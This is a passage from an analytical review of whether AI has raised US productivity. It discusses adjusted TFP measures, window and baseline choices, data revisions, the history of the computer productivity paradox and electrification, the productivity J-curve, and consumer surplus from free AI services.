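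Furman, who had been sceptical, accepted Brynjolfsson's view on March 5, when the bureau published its 2.8 percent figure. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review that aleximas wrote and updates as new studies appear, summarises Furman's analysis. Productivity had grown by 2.8 percent over one year, 2.5 percent a year over two years and 2.2 percent a year over six. It was also 2.2 percent above the level that the Congressional Budget Office had predicted in January 2020. Furman cited these data and the growing number of studies that find gains from AI inside businesses.

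Only the business studies are evidence about AI in particular. The national figures would look the same if something else had raised productivity by the same amount. The one-year figure also fell by about a quarter of a point almost at once, when the fourth-quarter figure was cut on March 24. The six-year figure changed much less, but half of those six years came before the release of ChatGPT.

### Removing capital and utilisation

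The acceleration almost vanishes with a different measure. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports that labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. Utilisation-adjusted TFP, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes, grew by 0.07 percent over the same period.

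The bank starts from TFP, which already excludes capital deepening and labour quality. It then removes changes in utilisation, which is how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per hour of work without any new technology, and this appears in ordinary TFP as a gain in efficiency.

No agency records how hard people work or how long each machine runs, so utilisation has to be inferred. The economist John Fernald, who built the series, used a method he had developed with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball. It starts from the idea that a firm facing a rush of orders will stretch everything at once: people stay later, work faster and run the machines longer. Of these, statisticians observe only the longer hours. If the three move together, hours per worker can stand in for the other two:

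growth of utilisation = β × growth of hours per worker, relative to trend

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth of utilisation

Researchers estimate β separately for different industries from past business cycles, then combine the results. Suppose β is 1.5 and hours per worker rise 0.4 percent faster than their trend. Utilisation then grows by 0.6 percent, and subtracting this from TFP growth of 0.8 percent leaves adjusted growth of 0.2 percent.

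Capital deepening and labour quality explain part of the 2.4-point gap between labour productivity growth of 2.5 percent and adjusted TFP growth, but CSIS describes the result as though removing utilisation had left almost nothing of the 2.5 percent. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' accounts for 2025, capital deepening and labour quality contributed about 1.3 points of labour productivity growth. If they were about as large in the San Francisco data, utilisation would account for only 1.1 points of the gap. New data centres raise labour productivity through capital deepening, so AI investment could make a sizeable contribution even with adjusted TFP growth near zero.

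Capital deepening is also an imperfect measure of an investment boom. Sytsma found that its contribution had risen, whereas CSIS reports that growth in capital had slowed since 2013–2019. Both can be true because capital deepening measures capital per hour. For example, if capital growth slows from 3.0 to 2.5 percent a year while growth in hours slows from 1.6 to 0.3 percent, growth in capital per hour rises from 1.4 to 2.2 percent.

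The 0.07 percent figure is also much less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Adjusted TFP is what remains after several subtractions, so it contains any errors in output, hours, capital, labour quality and β. The March revision to fourth-quarter output alone amounted to almost 0.3 points of growth over a year, about four times the reported increase in adjusted TFP. Even before the adjustment, TFP growth varies widely from year to year. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* gives about 3.5 percent for 2021, a negative figure for 2022 and 1.0 percent for 2023.

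The method can also count other changes as changes in utilisation. Average hours rise if part-time workers lose their jobs, even when the remaining workers work no harder. If AI lets some employees finish early, their shorter hours look like slack. The method can also miss real changes in utilisation, because running a server day and night for AI customers may not affect anyone's working hours. The adjustment works best when hours, effort and machine use are related much as they were in earlier business cycles, and the years after the pandemic were unusual.

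The San Francisco figure is still useful evidence against a large and sudden jump in efficiency. If AI added two points to TFP growth that year, either something else subtracted nearly as much or the error was very large. But the figure cannot rule out an effect of a few tenths of a point, which could easily go undetected in a series with errors this large. The Economist's own rough estimate of AI's contribution was 0.25 to 0.5 points over a year, which it considered almost certainly too generous. The San Francisco figure also covers a single year, so it shows little about the trend.

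### Choosing the window and the baseline

Even with the same measure, labour productivity, growth rates can differ greatly depending on the starting and ending quarters. The table uses US nonfarm business labour productivity from the September edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), except for the 2022 and 2023 growth rates, which come from the March edition. The last two columns compare growth in each window with the series' averages of 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and 2.1 percent a year since 1947.

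| Window | Growth per year | Compared with 2007–2019 | Compared with the average since 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, annualised | 1.4% | −0.1 points | −0.7 points |
| Two quarters to the second quarter of 2026, annualised | 1.1% | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| One year to the second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| One year to the first quarter of 2026 | 2.9% | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Two years to the second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | +0.7 | +0.1 |
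| 2022 to 2025, annual averages | 2.4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| 2021 to 2025, annual averages | 1.4% | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | +0.6 | 0.0 |

The two one-year windows differ by 0.7 points although they share three of their four quarters. Productivity fell in the first quarter of 2025, when companies were stocking up on imports before the tariffs. A window that starts in that quarter measures growth from a low point, and moving the start forward by three months removes most of the advantage.

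Starting from 2022 has a similar effect. Productivity fell by 1.5 percent that year, so some of the later growth was recovery. CSIS notes that productivity growth has nearly doubled since 2022, to 2.4 percent a year from 1.3 percent in 2013–2019. Starting one year earlier lowers the average to 1.4 percent, about the same as in 2013–2019. That window is no fairer, because it begins when productivity was still unusually high after the pandemic. With so few years of data, a single bad year can determine whether growth appears to have accelerated.

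Comparing one peak of the business cycle with the next is meant to avoid this problem. Productivity tends to swing when firms lay people off and rehire them, and two peaks should be at a similar stage of that process. Furman's six-year window runs from the fourth quarter of 2019, the last peak before the pandemic, to the end of 2025. Productivity grew 2.2 percent a year over that window, which was the second-best rate since 1973, behind the dotcom years, but only average for the period since the Second World War. The end of 2025 was not a known peak, because the expansion had not finished.

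The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of years. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* puts average growth since 1948 at 2.2 percent and says today's rate is about the same, which leaves no acceleration to attribute to AI. Brynjolfsson's baseline of 1.4 percent is the average for the past decade, and CSIS's 1.3 percent is the average for 2013–2019. Using either of these lower baselines implies that productivity growth would have stayed that low without AI, while using the long-run average implies that it would have recovered anyway. Neither assumption can be tested with productivity data alone.

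Furman's comparison with the CBO forecast is a better attempt at a counterfactual, because the CBO made that forecast in January 2020, before generative AI was in wide use. After six years, productivity is 2.2 percent above the forecast, so it has grown about 0.4 points a year faster than the CBO expected. This is a little over half the gap from the comparison with 2007–2019. But the forecasters also did not foresee the pandemic, the surge in remote work or other later events, so the 0.4 points include the effects of those too.

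### Quarterly rates and revisions

The third quarter of 2026 shows that productivity can grow quickly in one quarter but more slowly over the year. Productivity rose at an annualised 3.6 percent, compared with a forecast of 2.8 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). That is a rise of about 0.9 percent from the second quarter. 金融界's *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (2026), an article generated by AI, called this the fastest pace in a year and suggested that the boom in capital spending was raising efficiency.

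The 2.1 percent growth over the year is close to the average of the last four annualised quarterly rates, so it depends on which quarter drops out as well as which comes in. The four quarters to the second quarter of 2026 had rates of 5.2, 1.6, 0.8 and 2.1 percent, an average of 2.4. When the third quarter's 3.6 percent replaced the 5.2 percent from a year earlier, the average fell to 2.0, even though 3.6 percent was the highest of the four rates now included.

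The bureau reported second-quarter productivity growth of 1.4 percent in August and again in September, then raised it to 2.1 percent in the November release. It had initially put first-quarter growth at 0.8 percent, but lowered that figure in June after the Commerce Department cut its estimate of GDP growth from 2.0 to 1.6 percent (Quartz, 2026). By August the first-quarter figure was back at 0.8 percent, up from 0.3, according to Briefing.com's *Productivity Rises in Q2; Jobless Claims Inch Higher* (2026).

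Revisions to hours worked can change measured productivity growth as much as revisions to output. In January 2026 the bureau estimated that productivity had grown by 1.9 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025, and by September it had raised that estimate to 2.5 percent. The benchmark revision to employment, which had prompted Brynjolfsson's article, accounts for at least part of the increase. The bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged.

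Revisions of this size can make an apparent boom look like a slowdown. In May, The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* put trend productivity growth in nonfarm business at 2.5 percent, the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. In August, Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026) reported that growth had weakened somewhat, with three consecutive quarters below 2 percent. The November revision raised the latest of those quarters to at least 2 percent.

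### Nonfarm business and the whole economy

Nonfarm business produced about 76 percent of American GDP in 2025. Productivity in much of the rest, such as government and nonprofit hospitals, is hard to measure. Statisticians value most government output at what it costs to produce, so if AI helps a tax office answer twice as many letters with the same staff, measured output barely changes.

A productivity gain in nonfarm business therefore means a smaller gain for the whole economy. If productivity growth in nonfarm business rises by 0.7 points and nothing changes elsewhere, growth for the whole economy rises by only about half a point. This difference in coverage also explains why calculations from GDP often disagree with the official productivity series. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put GDP growth at an annualised 3.4 percent, slightly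 less than the 3.6 percent growth in nonfarm productivity. GDP divided by total hours would have grown by 3.6 percent only if total hours had fallen.

Productivity growth varies even more across narrower sectors. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 1.1 percent in manufacturing and 3.1 percent in nonfinancial corporations, against 2.2 percent in nonfarm business. Nonfinancial corporations produce only about half of GDP, so their higher figure is limited evidence of a national boom. The bureau also calculates their output from costs and incomes, including profits, so the corporate series can diverge from the nonfarm one even when the way people work hasn't changed.

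## The computer productivity paradox and how it was resolved

Slok's February 2026 remark that AI was everywhere except in the macroeconomic data echoed an earlier one about computers. Robert Solow, the economist who pioneered growth accounting, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists spent the next decade trying to explain this "Solow paradox". After 1995 American productivity growth picked up sharply, and they turned to explaining the increase. Economists can now check both sets of explanations against later evidence.

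In the slowdown Solow had in mind, American labour productivity growth fell from 2.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 percent a year afterwards, according to *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998). TFP growth fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent. But this slowdown is not evidence that computers did nothing. If computers had added 0.3 percentage points a year while other causes subtracted 2.1, productivity growth would have fallen by the same 1.8 points. The Harvard economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, thought the slowdown was a real puzzle but "not a computer problem".

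### Why the gains might have been missing

The simplest explanation was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, made this case using growth accounting, in which

contribution of computers = computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock

According to *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000), the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year in the early 1990s, but hardware accounted for only 1.4 percent of business income, so it added 0.014 × 17 = 0.24 percentage points to annual growth. Triplett reports that in Oliner and Sichel's earlier work, assuming unusually high returns on computers raised the contribution only from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4.

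No one observes the share of income that computers earn, so economists using this method infer it from the cost of owning them. For a personal computer in 1997, Oliner and Sichel added a normal profit of 4 percent, depreciation of 30 percent and 34 percent for the falling price of computers. A computer worth $1,000 therefore had to earn $680 a year to justify owning it, and they assumed that it did. Under that assumption, computers that achieved nothing would still count as contributing to growth, just as idle AI servers do.

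Triplett also pointed out that computers' small share can explain why they added little to output or labour productivity, but not why TFP hardly grew, because TFP excludes the contribution of capital.

Griliches suspected that the output statistics were at fault, because more than 70 percent of private computer investment went to trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services, where output is hard to measure. Triplett gives the example of cash machines. A machine handles a transaction for about half of what a teller costs, but customers withdraw smaller amounts and make about twice as many transactions. The bank saves little, and customers gain convenience that the statistics leave out.

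Triplett thought this explanation probably pointed in the right direction but was too weak to resolve the paradox. A constant error would lower measured growth by the same amount before and after 1973. To explain the slowdown, either the errors had to grow or the badly measured industries had to become a much larger share of the economy. Triplett found little evidence that the errors had grown, and the service industries had not expanded enough. Any such change would also have been gradual, whereas the slowdown was abrupt.

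Others thought the gains were smaller than they looked. Triplett cites a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information technology projects before completion. Some successful projects also benefited their owners at someone else's expense. A trader with a faster computer may make money by beating slower traders, but this adds little to national output.

People may also have judged progress by the number of new products, although productivity growth depends on the rate of improvement. The average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products after 1972 than before, but their range only about doubled from 1972 to 1994, after quadrupling from 1948 to 1972.

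### Waiting for the electric motor

The most influential explanation was that the gains would come late. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had followed the same course. The light bulb dates from 1879, but by the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories (*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). David found no effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. By then, electric motors provided slightly more than half of factory power.

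*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes why factories took so long to benefit fully from electric power. Factories built for steam or water power distributed it through heavy shafts and belts. At first, many owners just added an electric motor to turn a section of shafting, which drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the whole factory. But few wanted to scrap a working factory to get these benefits, so many waited until the old one wore out or they had reason to build a new one.

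Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing, which had been below 1 percent a year for some three decades, exceeded 5 percent a year in the 1920s. It accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if a technology they all used was responsible.

Even so, David and Wright do not attribute all of the productivity growth to electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. These changes could also have raised productivity in many industries at once.

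By the end of the 1930s British factories used electricity about as widely as American ones, but TFP growth in British manufacturing had risen only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent in 1924–1937. This supports the view that electrification helped, but also suggests that the size of the American boom depended on labour markets, schooling and management as well.

Triplett doubted that computers would follow the same path as electricity, because their price histories differed. Computing power became more than two thousand times cheaper in about 45 years, while electricity prices began to fall only in the fourth decade of electric power. Cheap computers quickly replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters. Since people usually computerise the most valuable tasks first, Triplett expected later uses to be worth less and so did not expect a large delayed gain.

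### Dividing up the boom

Syverson estimates that productivity growth rose to nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004. By 2000, Solow had accepted that the paradox was obsolete. Gordon (2000) notes in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* that faster growth in the late 1990s and data revisions had both helped to make it obsolete.

Labour productivity growth in nonfarm business rose from 1.61 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.66 percent in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel, who had earlier explained why computers contributed so little, used essentially the same method to credit most of this acceleration to information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment. They divided the increase as follows.

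| Source of faster labour productivity growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.46 |
| More efficient production of computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| More efficient production of other chips | 0.11 |
| TFP in the rest of nonfarm business | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Labour quality | −0.13 |
| Total | 1.05 |

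The first two rows are IT's contribution, about two thirds of the total. The first row is capital deepening among firms that used IT, and the second is faster TFP growth among firms that made it.

Chip making was a tiny industry, but its efficiency grew so fast that it affected the national figures. Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP in semiconductors grew by 45 percent a year in 1996–99. The industry's output equaled only 0.9 percent of nonfarm business output, so its contribution was about 0.009 × 45 = 0.4 points a year. They inferred this growth from prices. If chips kept getting cheaper while wages and materials did not, manufacturers must have been producing more from the same inputs. A fall in profit margins could also have lowered prices, but margins at Intel, the largest chip maker, had risen.

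The estimated contribution of computers to output growth rose from 0.24 percentage points to about 0.6 by the late 1990s. The estimate multiplies hardware's share of income by the growth rate of its stock, and both had risen, to 1.8 percent and 36 percent a year. The small early estimate and the larger later one are therefore compatible. But both assume that computers earned a return equal to their cost, so the later estimate does not prove that firms had finally learned to use them.

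Other assumptions gave very different results, and even determined whether computers appeared to help or hurt growth. Oliner and Sichel estimated that hardware added 0.58 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–98, while their Federal Reserve colleague Karl Whelan estimated 0.82. Most of the gap came from Whelan's assumption that old computers stayed fully productive until firms retired them. Another colleague, Michael Kiley, estimated minus 0.27 points for 1985–98, after subtracting the cost of the disruption that new computers caused. Oliner and Sichel thought he had exaggerated this cost.

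Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, divided the overall acceleration similarly. They compared 1995–98 with 1990–95 and attributed 0.49 percentage points to capital deepening and 0.63 to TFP, with slower growth in labour quality subtracting 0.12. They traced much of the TFP gain to the industries that made IT. Finance, insurance, real estate and other services had bought a lot of computers, but their productivity grew slowly. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little sign that progress in making computers had spilled over to the firms using them, though they allowed that poor measurement of services might explain part of this.

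#### Gordon's sceptical account

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued that part of the boom was temporary. Productivity tends to grow faster than its trend when output does, and output was growing at a pace that even optimists thought unsustainable. Oliner and Sichel report that in 1999 he put the rise in trend growth at only 0.3 points and attributed all of it to computer manufacturers. Labour productivity at these firms had been growing by 25.1 percent a year, and they had made up 0.9 percent of nonfarm business output. After 1995 the figures were 35.1 and 1.5 percent. Their contribution therefore rose by

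0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1 = 0.3 points

Gordon initially attributed the whole acceleration in trend productivity growth to computer manufacturers. After the government revised the national accounts in October 1999, he raised his estimate of the acceleration to 0.5 percentage points. Computer manufacturers still accounted for only 0.3 points, which left 0.2 for the rest of the economy.

In the 2000 paper, Gordon attributed growth to efficiency gains in making durable goods, such as computers and machinery, and to investment in computers outside that sector. But he found no acceleration in trend total factor productivity in the other 88 percent of the economy, and he thought the greatest benefits of computers had already come.

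The next few years provided evidence against the idea that the boom was mainly cyclical. Output per hour rose by about 2 percent over the four quarters of 2001, even though it was a recession year. But those years did not fit a simple IT explanation either. Technology firms' share prices collapsed and companies cut their IT spending, so both making and using IT contributed less to productivity growth, yet productivity growth stayed high until about 2004. Delayed benefits from earlier investment could explain this, but so could other causes. By the 2010s productivity growth had fallen to about 1.5 percent, so the computer boom had lasted roughly a decade.

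#### Industry evidence

If computers raised productivity among their users, the industries that bought the most should have improved the most. Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, found that productivity growth accelerated in many industries, including wholesale and retail trade, and that the acceleration was closely linked to their accumulation of IT capital. This is better evidence about computer use than a national total, and it counts against Gordon's view that the gains barely extended beyond durable manufacturing. But the same link could appear if industries bought more computers because their productivity was already rising.

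*US Productivity Growth 1995–2000* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2001) gave less credit to computers. It found that six sectors accounted for almost all of the net acceleration in productivity growth: retail, wholesale, securities, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. Retail alone contributed about a quarter, and much of that came from Walmart and from competitors copying its methods. Walmart used a lot of IT, but it also had very large stores and well-organised logistics, so the same growth could be attributed to the computers or to the way the company used them.

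Stiroh's finding that gains were widespread is compatible with McKinsey's list of six sectors. Suppose six industries each add 0.2 points to national growth, 30 others each add 0.02 and 20 more each subtract 0.03. The 30 small gains and 20 small losses cancel out, so the six account for the entire net acceleration of 1.2 points, even though 36 of the 56 industries improved. The concentration of gains also matters for forecasts because, as Stiroh observed, if a single industry had produced the whole revival, a slowdown in that industry could have ended it.

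### Computer users without the computer makers

With more years of data, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, questioned whether economists had resolved the paradox. They studied 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 and ranked them by the share of investment spent on computers. Using a form of difference-in-differences, they compared how output per worker had changed since 1980 in industries with more and less computer investment.

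At first, each standard deviation of extra computer investment appeared to make an industry's productivity grow by about 10 percent more per decade. But the sample included 28 industries that made computers and related equipment. When Acemoglu and colleagues removed them, the advantage peaked at only a few percent in the late 1990s and had vanished by 2009. Pooling makers and users of a technology can therefore make efficiency in producing it look like a benefit of using it.

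A government survey of factories' use of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, provided a more direct measure of adoption. On this measure, heavy users did have faster productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s, but not after 1999.

Surprisingly, output fell in computer-intensive industries relative to others in the 1990s. Productivity rose because employment fell faster. If output falls by 10 percent and employment by 15 percent, output per worker rises by about 6 percent. Automation could reduce employment in this way, but it would not normally reduce output, because lower costs should allow an industry to cut prices and sell more. Competition from imports could produce the same figures if it closed the least productive factories and so raised the industry's average productivity.

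These results cover only manufacturing, while most computers went to other industries. A comparison between industries would also miss any benefit that reached all of them equally, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. The results do not show that computers were useless outside the factories that made them, nor do they contradict Stiroh's evidence on wholesale and retail trade. But they weaken the claim that the boom resolved the paradox. There is strong evidence that making computers raised American productivity in the late 1990s, but the gains from using them are harder to establish.

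### Applying the history to AI

The computer paradox shows that a technology can contribute to growth without showing up in national productivity figures. Oliner and Sichel estimated that computer hardware added roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth through the early 1990s, while observers complained that they could see no effect. An AI effect of that size would be just as easy to miss today, so Slok's failure to find one in February 2026 is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

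Syverson draws on David's work to argue that firms need time to retrain workers and reorganise before they benefit fully from AI. Much of that effort is not recorded as investment, which can lower measured productivity at first (the productivity J-curve). Reorganisation could plausibly delay the gains, but the AI boom differs from the computer boom in ways that affect what we should expect to see in the statistics.

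One difference between AI and the earlier computer boom is where the hardware is made. In Oliner and Sichel's table, more efficient production of computers and chips accounted for over a third of the acceleration in American productivity. Most AI chips are now made in Asia, so gains in manufacturing them will mostly raise productivity there.

Computer prices were also rising in the third quarter of 2026, whereas in 1995–98 they fell by 28 percent a year after adjusting for quality. Jorgenson and Stiroh saw that fall as the reason firms replaced other inputs with computers. Better software can still make AI cheaper to use when servers become more expensive, but hardware prices are not driving adoption in the way that produced the 1990s boom.

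The length of past delays is not a reliable guide either. Factory electrification took about four decades to raise productivity, and a similar time passed between the first commercial computers and the boom of the late 1990s. For AI, the count could start with the research of the 1950s, the advances in neural networks around 2012 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A four-decade delay would put the boom in the 1990s, the 2050s or the 2060s respectively. Unless forecasters choose the starting point and the expected delay in advance, they can attribute any number of disappointing years to the delay.

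David and Wright themselves warned against using the history of electricity to predict a computer boom. They thought the comparison could show that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge had to follow, because the outcome depended on business and policy decisions that no one had yet made. Although the boom had already begun when they wrote this in 1999, the comparison was still not a valid basis for predicting it.

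The choice of examples also introduces selection bias. People who expect an AI boom cite electricity and computers because both eventually coincided with one. Suppose that 20 technologies attract large investments and show no national productivity gain for many years, and that 4 of them later produce a boom. Someone who studies only those 4 will find that every boom followed a long delay, but a technology still in such a delay has only a 20 percent chance of producing a boom. Few people now cite nuclear power as a reason to be patient about AI, although its supporters in the 1950s expected it to make electricity cheap enough to transform industry.

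Calling AI a general purpose technology does not remove this problem. Such a technology is used in many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, and economists usually apply the term once they know how things turned out. David and Wright worried in 1999 that the list, which already ran from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, was getting out of hand. To estimate from history how likely AI is to raise national productivity, researchers would need to list technologies that looked equally promising at a similar age, including the disappointments, and count how many went on to raise it.

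## Output and investment that the statistics miss

An insurer usually has to retrain its claims handlers and rewrite its procedures before AI makes it more productive. This work can bring benefits for years, just as a new office can. National accountants count the office as investment, and therefore as output, but treat the retraining as a running cost. Economists call assets such as trained staff and better procedures intangible capital, because they are valuable but have no physical form. The US Commerce Department has counted software as investment since 1999 and research and development since 2013, but still leaves out most training and reorganisation.

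### How the productivity J-curve works

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, showed that leaving intangible capital out of the statistics can make productivity growth look too low while a general purpose technology is new, and too high later. At first, firms move staff from producing goods and services to building intangible capital. Statisticians count the hours these staff work but not the capital they build, which lowers measured productivity. Later, the capital helps firms produce more of the goods and services that statisticians count. Economists who leave the capital out of their growth accounts then attribute the extra output to total factor productivity.

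An early version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), gives the formula in its simplest form:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (income from unrecorded capital ÷ output) × growth of that capital − (unrecorded investment ÷ output) × growth of that investment

Multiplying a component's share of output by its growth rate gives its change as a percentage of output. Measured growth is therefore too low whenever unrecorded investment rises by more than the extra income from capital firms have already built.

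Suppose that recorded labour and capital stay constant and true TFP grows by 1 percent a year. Firms reorganise for AI in years 1 to 4. Each unit they invest adds about 0.2 units to annual output from the next year on, and for simplicity this capital never wears out.

| Year | Unrecorded investment | Unrecorded capital at start of year | Measured output | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
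| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100.0 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 100.2 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 101.6 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 104.1 | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 106.4 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 107.4 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In year 1 the economy produces 101 units, but one of them is reorganisation, so statisticians count 100 and see no growth. In year 4, true TFP growth adds 1.0 points, the two extra units of capital add 0.4, and staff returning to recorded production add another 1.0. Someone who saw only the measured figures would think AI had achieved nothing for two years and then caused a boom. Most of the apparent boom comes from firms winding down their reorganisation rather than from the returns on what they built.

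Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate unrecorded capital. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that accountants missed. In 2018 they estimated that each dollar of research and development capital was associated with two to three dollars of market value. They lacked similar company data for computers, so they relied on an older estimate of about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, and mostly assumed $10.

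In the published version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that true TFP was 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017 because of unrecorded capital related to computer hardware and software. This gap built up over decades. If it had grown evenly since 1990, official TFP growth would have been too low by about half a percentage point a year. The estimate covers computing in general, of which AI was then a small part.

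The method assumes that investors price companies correctly. Share prices can also be high because a company faces little competition or investors are too optimistic. Applied to the AI boom, the method could count a stock market bubble as intangible capital, even if firms had not retrained any workers.

### Evidence from American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve inside manufacturing firms. They worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory 2021 survey of factories. The survey predated ChatGPT, and the questions covered uses such as machine vision, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. Only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI, according to a companion paper by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*.

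McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI produced more value added, but the difference disappeared when they compared plants of similar size in the same industry. After they also controlled for management practices, equipment and other digital technology, each standard deviation of extra AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity.

One study compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017 with the same firms in 2012, when it assumed that hardly any used AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a fall of about 2 percent in total factor productivity.

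McElheran and colleagues used as their instrumental variable whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Managers who did not name it used more AI, and the researchers argue that AI expertise has little to do with how well someone runs a factory. With this method, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered TFP by about 44 percent. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise and would not have done so otherwise, about 3 percent of the sample. These plants tended to be less digitised than average and were less likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters, so AI may have disrupted them unusually badly.

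As a check, McElheran and colleagues looked at plants that make small custom orders and at single-plant firms, two groups in which expertise did not lead to more AI use. If expertise affected productivity only through AI, it should not affect productivity in these groups, and they found no significant effect. But even in the full sample, the instrument raised AI use by only about 8 percent, so a small flaw in it could cause a large error in the estimate. The 44 percent figure is less convincing than the fact that all three methods show a loss.

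The evidence for the later rise is weaker. Firms that used AI by 2017 grew faster in employment, sales and labour productivity over the next four years. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity. But these comparisons include only businesses that survived until 2021. If the disruption closed some of the weakest adopters, the remaining ones would look better even if AI had helped none of them. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* described the J-curve evidence as "causal", while the December 2025 version is more cautious.

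McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". Plants that adopted AI accumulated unfinished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Older plants also gave up useful management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers, which could explain roughly half of their fall in TFP. The statistics would understate the economy's performance if a dip in national productivity came from unrecorded investment, but not if it came from factories that really were running badly.

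### Making the J-curve testable

A common objection to the J-curve is that productivity data can never count against it, because weak growth can be read as the dip and strong growth as the rise. Syverson argues that AI could be having an effect even if growth stayed slow while AI was widely used. The Decoder reported that Brynjolfsson attributed strong growth in 2025 to the upswing of the curve.

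Under the J-curve, measured growth exceeds true growth only when unrecorded investment levels off, or at least rises by less than the income from earlier investment. AI was still spreading in 2026, so firms were probably still increasing their spending on training and reorganisation. In that case, the J-curve predicts that measured growth would be too low. The strong growth of 2025 could still be real, or it could be a return on earlier investment in cloud computing and older kinds of machine learning. But attributing it to returns on earlier investment in generative AI requires evidence that firms had done most of their reorganising.

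Researchers could ask firms how many hours their staff spend on training and on redesigning work, and make predictions from the answers before seeing the productivity data. Measured productivity should fall and recover earliest in the firms that reorganised first, and fall furthest in those that spent the most hours on it. If early and late adopters all recovered in the same quarter, a general rise in demand would be a better explanation. McElheran and colleagues observed some of the reorganisation directly, but not the year each plant adopted AI, so they could not trace the full sequence.

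The prediction also needs a time limit, because Syverson says that for earlier technologies the period of understated productivity could last well over a decade.

### Free services and consumer surplus

Households can use a basic chatbot for free, so no purchase enters GDP. Free AI can even lower GDP. If someone cancels a $15-a-month translation service because a free chatbot works just as well, measured consumption falls by $15 a month, although the person has lost nothing.

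A free service can be valued by its consumer surplus, the difference between the most that people would pay for it and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it free has a surplus of $50 a month. This is a reasonable measure of how much people benefit, but GDP also leaves out the surplus from everything else, including tap water and antibiotics. Adding it for AI alone would exaggerate AI's share of growth.

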